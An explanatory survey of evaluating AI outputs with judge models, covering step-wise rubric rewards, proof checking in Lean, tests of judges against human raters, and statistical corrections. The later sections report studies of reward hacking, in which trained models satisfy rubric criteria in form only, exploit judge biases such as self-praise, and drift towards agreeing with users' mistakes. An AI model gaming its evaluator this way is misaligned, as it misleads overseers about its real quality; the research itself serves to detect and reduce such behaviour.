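Sound steps should not lead to a wrong answer, yet the judge found no wrong step in 18 solutions with wrong answers. Either the judge missed a mistake, the answer key was wrong, or the solution was cut off before its final answer. The problem was more common on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Across three models, the judge found no wrong step in 11 of 59 solutions with a wrong answer (19%), even though its instructions included the right answer.

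The judge also had to assume that all earlier steps were correct. If step 2 contains a mistake and step 3 follows correctly from it, step 3 counts as right. Xie and colleagues find that 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right, including steps that build on a mistake.

### From step labels to a process reward

A process reward scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Early process rewards relied on human labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels for single steps. Annotators marked steps as good, bad or neutral, and usually stopped at the first bad one. Stopping there saves time and avoids having to decide how to label a step that follows logically from a false one.

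A process reward model is trained on solution steps that people have marked as right or wrong. It reads the problem and the solution so far and estimates the probability p that the latest step is right. The loss is −ln p for a step marked right and −ln(1 − p) for one marked wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a score for the whole solution.

Take a problem from Xie and colleagues. Nonzero real numbers x and y satisfy x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Suppose that a model writes:

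1. Multiply the two equations: (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12.
2. Expand the left side: xy + 1 + 1/(xy) = 12.
3. Subtract 1 from both sides: xy + 1/(xy) = 10.

The answer, 10, is right, but the expansion in step 2 should contain 2 instead of 1, and step 3 subtracts 1 from 12 and gets 10. The two mistakes cancel out, so an answer checker gives full marks. A person would mark step 2 as the first wrong step. A good process reward model might give the steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.20. The product, about 0.01, is the solution's score. Three steps at 0.98 would score 0.94.

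Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct penalises long solutions. Thirty steps at 0.98 each give a score of only 0.55, even if all of them are right. Some developers therefore use the lowest probability instead of the product.

Human step labels are expensive because annotators have to follow the mathematics. Math-Shepherd, another early project, labels steps automatically. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the known answer. This is cheaper than human labeling, but it credits a wrong step whenever the model later recovers from it, as in the example above.

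### Step-wise Rubric Rewards

Xie and colleagues use a rubric for each problem instead of human step labels. GPT-5 solves the problem several times. A program separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 compares the two groups to write the rubric's criteria. Each criterion describes a step that a solution should contain, a likely mistake, or an especially good idea. During training, a smaller judge model decides which criteria apply to a solution and which step each one belongs to.

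In total, the expected steps are worth 0.8 points, the mistakes −1 and the good ideas 1. The rubric for the problem above has three expected steps, so each is worth 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. Its one listed mistake is a wrong expansion, especially one that omits the 2.

| Step | What the judge should find | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies the equations, as expected | +0.27 |
| 2 | Expands the product wrongly | −1.00 |
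| 3 | Reaches 10, but not from the expected line | 0 |

The rubric also gives 1 bonus point for finding the result without solving for x and y separately, which this solution does. If the judge assigns this bonus to step 2, it cancels the penalty for the mistake. Assigning each criterion to the right step therefore matters as much as deciding whether it applies.

The method then compares each step's score with the scores for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Ignoring the bonus, suppose seven other attempts expand the product correctly and get 0.27 for step 2. After the adjustment, their steps get +0.38 each and the wrong step gets −2.65. If all eight attempts give 10 as the final answer, a reward based only on that answer is the same for all of them, so only the rubric provides a useful signal.

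This comparison assumes that step 2 does roughly the same job in every attempt. If one solution expands the product in its second step and another in its third, the method compares steps that do different work. Without the adjustment, though, training collapsed and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 67.3% when training rewarded only the final answer. Summing the rubric points into one score per solution raised this to 69.0%, and scoring the steps separately raised it to 72.5%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 72.3%, 73.1% and 75.8%. With step scoring, the share of AIME solutions that kept rewriting and rechecking the same work also fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

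The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a right answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 when the rubric gave one score per solution. The difference is only four problems, and a judge model graded the steps.

### How accurate is the rubric judge?

Two authors checked the rubric judge on 664 criteria from 100 solutions. They agreed with it on whether a criterion was met 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). Where the judge and the authors each named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge and the authors agree on both the verdict and the step for only about 72% of such criteria.

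When the judge evaluated the same solutions ten times, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time, so most of its errors are systematic and asking it again won't remove them. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the two authors agreed with each other, so there is no rate of human agreement to compare the judge with. The check also doesn't cover the step judge that found mistakes in half of the solutions with right answers, because that judge had a different task and instructions.

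The rubrics themselves have had less human attention. Gemini 3 Flash rated 98.0% of 51,583 criteria as valid, but the two authors agreed with only 92% of its verdicts in a sample of 100, so the true share of valid criteria could easily be several points lower. The rubrics also list only about 1.2 likely mistakes per problem, so many actual mistakes have no criterion.

An inaccurate judge can still be good enough for training. Replacing the original judge with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, lowered the average score from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the 69.0% from training with one score per solution. Errors partly cancel out over thousands of solutions, as they do when a judge ranks models, but any single verdict may be wrong.

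### Written proofs

Many of the most important results in mathematics are proofs, which have no final answer to compare, so a grader has to decide whether every step follows and whether anything is missing.

Early judge models were far too generous. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts and two language models grade the same model-written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The two judge models gave up to 20 times as many points as the experts. Both models are now long out of date, and current models are much better at mathematics. But the step judge of Xie and colleagues found no fault in 19% of wrong AIME solutions even though it was given the right answer, and someone grading a proof has no such answer to check against.

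False rejects are most likely when the grader compares solutions with a reference proof or a list of expected steps. In the check of 100 solutions, those with a right answer contained only 74.2% of the steps in the rubrics. Some probably skipped an important step, while others may have used a different valid method. A grader that deducts points for every missing step would penalise both.

Even a judge with a low false-accept rate is likely to accept a wrong proof if a model makes enough wrong attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong proofs, and a model writes 64 proofs of an open problem, all wrong. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. A researcher who reads only the accepted proofs will then almost certainly be reading a wrong one. An expert can check a proof for an olympiad problem, which people know how to solve, in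 minutes, but a long proof of an open problem can take experts months to read.

### What a proof in Lean settles

Lean removes most of this uncertainty. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved. A persuasive style has no effect on the result. A model can therefore submit thousands of failed proofs without making a false accept more likely. (Lean does allow a placeholder, `sorry`, in place of a missing proof, and users can add axioms of their own, so a reviewer should have Lean list everything the proof relies on.)

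AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, cite a Lean formalisation of the generalised version, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The original hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, states this as follows:

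```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The claim is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The claim excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib assigns it one since a function in Lean must return something for every input.

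The kernel can't check whether these lines express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A version restricted to real numbers would look similar and be far easier to prove, because the zeta function's only real zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean would accept a proof of that version too, even though it would leave the Riemann hypothesis unresolved.

Conventions can also mislead people in simpler cases. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. Someone who translated the bill-splitting function directly into Lean could validly prove that it returns a number for every group size, even though the Python function crashes when the group size is zero.

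A person who checks a formal result has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, but can skip the proof. This is manageable for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short, it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and many mathematicians can read it. Kelly and colleagues also mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The prize problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements, so readers need to know which statement a formal proof establishes and how it relates to those four.

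The risk is greatest when a language model translates a little-known problem into Lean and then proves its own translation. The model may drop a condition or add assumptions that contradict each other, and Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions. One precaution is to have the model prove known facts from the same definitions. For example, a correct definition of the zeta function should give π²/6 at 2. This would expose many faulty definitions, but a wrong statement built from correct definitions would still pass. Someone who understands the original problem therefore still has to compare it with the translation.

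## How can one test whether an evaluator may stand in for human raters?

Developers usually judge an evaluator by how often it agrees with people on a sample, but agreement can be high because the sample is easy or because the raters and the evaluator make the same mistakes. Stricter tests compare the evaluator with individual raters. Statistical corrections can remove some of the evaluator's bias from an average score, but they need human labels, as do all of these tests.

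### What one agreement figure hides

An evaluator's agreement with human raters depends heavily on how many outputs deserve a pass. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge model helped decide whether the references in AI-written text exist. The researchers required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels before using the judge at scale, and their pipeline reached 96%. But this figure couldn't distinguish the pipeline from a judge that calls every citation real, so they labelled another 150 citations, including many suspected fabrications. When the judge overruled an automatic lookup and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. Verdicts of "fabricated" were right in 48 of 60. The worst results came from citations that the lookup had accepted without involving the judge, where only 12 of 20 were real.

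Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, also corrects for chance, and this can make good agreement look poor when one verdict is rare. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people labelled texts from several published studies. In four of these, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement exceeded 85%. With only 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot.

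Agreement also looks better on items the developer used to tune the judge, as it did for DeepSeek in the study by Kochelka and colleagues. A judge can also be consistent with itself and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use that had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but a strong bias towards answers in a particular position.

### The human ceiling

Comparing an evaluator's agreement with the human ceiling is fair only if both figures measure the same thing, and often they don't.

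Suppose three raters and a judge each get 80% of verdicts right, independently of one another. Any two raters then agree 68% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority 74% of the time. Comparing 74% with 68% makes the judge appear to beat the human ceiling, although it is only as accurate as each rater.

The choice of items can create the same illusion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) held out one human rater at a time and treated that person as the judge. On items chosen because the raters disagreed, even a human "judge" could appear to agree with the raters more than they agreed with one another. The ceiling set by human agreement can also be too high when a dataset leaves out the raters who disagreed most. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the preference datasets HelpSteer2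 and HelpSteer3 include only the three raters who agreed most, out of up to five.

It also matters which people set the ceiling. In the same paper, a range of judges had correlations of 0.13 to 0.55 with the average rating of three experts, but no higher than 0.06 with the average of five crowdworkers who had rated the same items. Some tasks allow several reasonable ratings, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) questions the usual practice of merging them into a single correct label.

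Even a fair comparison can mislead, because an average gives little weight to rare cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can check BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. A panel of three language models agreed with the majority of a separate group of readers on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But human readers don't support the intended answer for about 5.5% of the pairs, and the models found only 11% of these faulty pairs, while the five people found 44%. The models had high overall agreement because they nearly always sided with the benchmark, which is usually right.

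Agreement between people and the judge can't reveal a bias they share. If both favour long answers, this bias raises their agreement. Detecting it requires cases with a known right answer, such as texts with planted errors.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. At least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the judge labels them too. The test has four steps:

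1. Leave out one rater, say Ana. For each item, score how well her label matches those of the other raters, and how well the judge's label does. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the score is the share of the other raters who gave the same verdict. For numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from theirs.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as Ana, ρ(judge), and the share on which Ana scores at least as well as the judge, ρ(Ana). Ties count for both.
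3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε. The margin ε allows the judge to be somewhat worse, because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For instance, suppose the judge matches the other reviewers better than Ana does on 12 of 100 programs, Ana matches them better on 10, and the two tie on the other 78. Then ρ(judge) is 0.90 and ρ(Ana) is 0.88. A lead of two programs could easily be chance. But with a margin of 0.1, the judge only has to be less than 0.1 behind Ana, and the data support that (p ≈ 0.006).

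The margin is the most debatable part of the test. At 0.2, the judge still counts as beating Ana if she does better on 15 programs and the judge does better on only 5 (p ≈ 0.01). Experts' time is expensive, which is a reason to accept a slightly worse substitute. But people also tend to hire experts when mistakes have serious consequences, and a wide margin is hardest to defend in those cases.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images, so they missed the last two tasks. These are the results with a plain prompt:

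| Task | Raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
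| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Models can sometimes replace human raters, but the two tasks that every model failed are the closest to what judge models usually do. With four labelled examples in the prompt, two models passed on summaries, but none passed on MT-Bench with any prompt.

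Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. Most models passed on the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on fluency and on consistency with the source. On skin lesions, all the models passed on colour but did poorly on shape. A judge therefore needs a separate test for each criterion.

### Raters who share few items

Many projects spread their items over as many raters as possible, so few items have more than one label. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, has 4,270 human comparisons, but more than one person judged only 154 of the pairs. On those, people agreed with each other 59.1% of the time, give or take about 8 percentage points. The automatic judge matched people's choices 72.4% of the time after excluding the 30% of comparisons in which the person had no clear preference. With ties included as a third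 possible verdict, it matched them only 51% to 53% of the time. If the 59.1% also counts ties, the judge agrees with people less often than they agree with each other.

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes these requirements. The method draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and takes, for example, three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both versions. It repeats this many times, and the judge passes if alpha for the mixed panel stays within a margin of the all-human alpha in at least 95% of the draws. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement, so if the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may be up to 0.04 lower.

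About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which they considered unsuitable for earlier tests. When prompted to reason step by step, the judge passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%), although choosing among several prompts makes passing by chance more likely.

Both tests use the raters' shared opinion as the standard, so they penalise a judge for catching an error that all the raters missed. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass without representing a minority among the raters, and suggest testing the judge against each group separately where minority views matter. They recommend the test only when raters agree at least moderately beyond chance, with an alpha of 0.2 or more.

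### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with people as raters of 1,994 answers to questions. Three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and the models did the same.

A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieved. Correlation ignores a constant bias, however. In the paper's example, a judge whose scores are 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The second stage therefore compared each model's average kappa with the kappas among people, which averaged 0.801:

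z = (model's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

The paper calls models with z between −1 and 1 "human-like" and those above 1 "super-consistent". Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, so half reached the top tier.

The distinction between the two labels is too fine for the data. Three people form only three pairs, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. The human average also varies with the model in the group, so one model with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent while another with 0.806 counts as human-like. The broader result, that many models score such answers about as people do, is more convincing. But the models had a reference answer, which makes the job much easier, so the result doesn't show that they could judge an essay or a summary without one.

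### Why judges that agree can still be wrong

One possible way to avoid the expense of human labels is to use several judge models and trust them when they agree. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested a version of this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five judges from three companies applied a rubric, and an editor model that saw no human labels rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. As a control, the editor also rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random.

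On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control. The judges' agreement with experts didn't measurably change (Kendall's tau fell by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical answers and everyday conversations, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three datasets, the judges' agreement with humans was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the control criteria, though this could be chance.

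In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, had reported what looks like the opposite result. They also measured disagreement among judges, but they deleted the disputed criteria. If all judges agree about a criterion on a of n outputs, its score is

(1 + a) / (2 + n)

and their strictest filter keeps it if the score is at least 0.80. With ten outputs, a criterion survives if the judges agree on nine (0.83), but not if they agree on eight (0.75). On a set of legal tasks, this raised the judges' kappa with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743.

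The difference between deleting and rewriting criteria explains both results. The filter leaves the judges' majority vote on each surviving criterion unchanged. Kappa rises because the remaining criteria are easier to apply. For example, if a judge is right 90% of the time on eight clear criteria and 60% of the time on two vague ones, its accuracy is 84%. Deleting the vague ones raises this to 90% without improving the judge. Han and Kim kept the whole rubric, so the judges had to agree more closely with people on the same task. Rewriting a vague criterion can make every judge read it the same way, but not necessarily the way the experts read it.

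Disagreement among judges therefore helps identify criteria that a judge shouldn't apply alone. But deleting those criteria may remove important ones, and on one set of financial tasks the filter removed 338 of 624 criteria. Agreement is also weak evidence that the remaining verdicts are right. On the legal tasks, the judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%, and Chen and colleagues could see this gap only because they had human labels.

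If model judges must be unanimous, they can miss most of what people see. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), two models, each prompted to take four different perspectives, sorted groups of texts by disinformation narrative. Their majority verdict agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with one another. People had flagged 76 groups as relevant but outside the known narratives, the category that matters most to someone looking for new ones. All eight model votes agreed with the flag for only 12 of those groups.

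More verdicts also don't help if a judge consistently favors the wrong system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) covers 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference. For each pair, at most 100 human votes were enough to identify the better system reliably. Two judges needed only 25 verdicts to do the same for all but one pair. Three others failed to converge on the human result for 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs, no matter how many of the available verdicts the researchers used.

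### Correcting for a judge's error rates

If a developer needs only an overall pass rate, a biased judge can still be useful, provided that people have measured its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, s the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and t the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p consists of correct passes and false accepts:

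p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose that a judge passes 80% of outputs, and that tests against human labels show it passes 95% of good outputs and rejects 70% of bad ones. The true pass rate is then

(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

In 100 outputs, about 77 are good. The evaluator passes 73 of these, along with 7 of the 23 bad ones. The 77% estimate is only as precise as the measured error rates. If those were measured on 100 good and 50 bad outputs, the estimate is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

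The correction assumes that the judge's error rates also hold for the new outputs. If a newer model makes more plausible mistakes and the judge rejects only half of them, the true pass rate is 67%, but the formula still gives 77%. A result below 0% or well above 100% is a sign that the rates don't apply.

A weak judge also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If it passes 60% of good outputs and rejects 50% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.60 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.10, so a one-point error in the measured pass rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply in this situation.

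Even a good judge can overestimate how often a rare event occurs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. If such a judge called 4% of pairs similar, the correction would lower that to about 1%, because most of the matches would be false. But three mistakes are too few to estimate the false-match rate precisely, so the true share of similar pairs could be anywhere from zero to nearly 4%.

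*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the reverse problem, a judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. Without human labels, one can infer almost nothing about the true failure rate from a near-zero rate reported by such a judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction measures the judge's average bias directly. People label a small random sample of the outputs, and the judge scores both this sample and a much larger set. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the principle, which in its simplest form is

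corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (human average − judge's average on the shared sample)

If the judge averages 0.80 on the large set, and on the shared sample people average 0.72 while the judge averages 0.79, the corrected score is 0.80 + (0.72 − 0.79) = 0.73. The method also works for ratings and doesn't require separate error rates for good and bad outputs.

The gain over using the human labels alone can be small. Suppose the shared sample has 100 outputs, with 11 false accepts and 4 false rejects. The human labels alone give an estimate of 72%, plus or minus 9 points. The corrected estimate is 73%, plus or minus about 7.5. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it predicts people's labels poorly, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. The judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation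 between its verdicts and people's. Here that is 0.37, so 63 human labels with the judge give about the same precision as 100 without it. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The method fails when the shared sample isn't representative. If people label only suspicious outputs, which the judge might score 0.20 too high on average, the corrected score falls to 0.60. Tuning the judge on the shared sample makes its bias look smaller than it is. Neither correction removes the human raters' own errors, because both treat human labels as the truth.

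A developer can reuse the judge's error rates to correct a new model's scores if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's outputs. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require this assumption, but it needs new human labels for every model.

### How many human labels are enough?

In September 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommended that teams using prediction-powered inference collect at least 30 human labels for each condition they compare, such as each model. The paper's software doesn't report a corrected result with fewer than 15. Teams should choose the items to label at random and tune the judge on other data. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human labels is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The paper also advises labelling everything by hand, or using a trusted automatic metric, when the dataset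 is small or human raters don't agree well with one another.

These numbers apply to average scores. Checking whether a judge catches rare failures takes far more labelled outputs. If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 contains about five bad ones, and a judge that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such failures in general. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, and finding 29 bad outputs means labelling about 580 random ones. Labelling more of the suspicious outputs, as in the citation study, reduces the work, as long as the analysis weights each group by its true share of all outputs.

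## What happens when models are trained to raise the score?

Developers usually check an evaluator on outputs written before anyone used its scores for training. Training a model on those scores then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they are good or the evaluator overrates them. An evaluator whose scores closely matched human judgements before training may therefore match them much less closely afterwards. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a particular weakness in the evaluator.

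### How selection multiplies errors

Suppose 95% of a model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and an evaluator scores them exactly right. The other 5% are worthless, but the evaluator gives them 10. A system writes N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. It returns a worthless answer whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. Otherwise, it returns the best of N correctly scored answers, with an average quality of 10N/(N + 1).

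| Candidates | Winners that are worthless | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 19% | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 56% | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 96% | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four candidate answers improves quality. With more candidates, the score keeps rising but quality collapses, even though the evaluator still judges 95% of the model's answers correctly.

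The direction of the errors matters. If the evaluator instead gave a score of 0 to one in 20 good answers, the system would return another good one. Overall agreement with people doesn't distinguish these two evaluators.

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the model writes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a model answer trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user's mistake 3.1% of the time. They then calculated the effect of training it with a judge model that rewarded agreement with the user. In theory, such training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score, here exp(4 × score), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The calculated error rate after training was 37.7%.

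### Early measurements

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse when they optimised too hard for a reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on labels from this model, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

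When the system picked the best of N answers, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors outweigh that gain, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the true score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

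Random noise explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any apparent gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real, so quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Quality fell instead, so some of the errors must have been more harmful than such noise, such as the top marks given to worthless answers in the table.

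More preference data allows more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit. Ignoring constants, a gain 10% larger than 10,000 comparisons allow would then require about 69,000. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but these also used a large reward model in place of people.

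### Satisfying a criterion in form only

A rubric spells out what an answer needs, so it might seem harder to exploit than a reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the medical answers the small model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria.

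As training went on, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because once real improvement slows, random changes in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts account for more of the newly marked criteria. But the medical model also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, which suggests that its answers did get worse.

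The wrong credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented:

| Why the judge gave credit | Share | Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer met part of the requirement | 36.0% | Names fever and trouble breathing as warning signs | Names only fever |
| The answer implied something without stating it | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | "He doesn't need antibiotics for this cold" |
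| The answer was on the right topic but made a different claim | 29.4% | Advises seeing a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days | "See a doctor if you are worried" |

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, in nearly the same proportions. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of newly credited criteria, and this share did not rise during training.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges give credit to answers that lack the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Researchers have also submitted the same text in answer to every question on leaderboards scored by judge models, and obtained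 high win rates.

A training judge can score answers much higher than a stronger judge does. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on the hard subset of HealthBench. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Some of the initial 29 points may reflect a lenient judge, but constant leniency can't explain why one score fell as the other rose.

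Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut worked every time. Late in training, leaving out half of the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The gap on medical questions was still about 38 points.

These comparisons can't show which of a judge's biases caused the damage, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known ones by adding a bonus to the judge's score for a feature such as self-praise or certain words (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score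 from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Training against an incomplete rubric can make answers worse, even when the judge is accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with the stronger judge, then had their panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

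The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on correct facts or the absence of unwanted content. Nobody can list every way an answer could mislead, though the facts it should include are easy to list. The panel's members had matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but that check covered individual criteria, so it doesn't show that people would also prefer the untrained model.

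### Fewer passes for failed agents

Three methods from 2026 try to make evaluators harder to exploit. People did not judge the outputs in any of their main tests.

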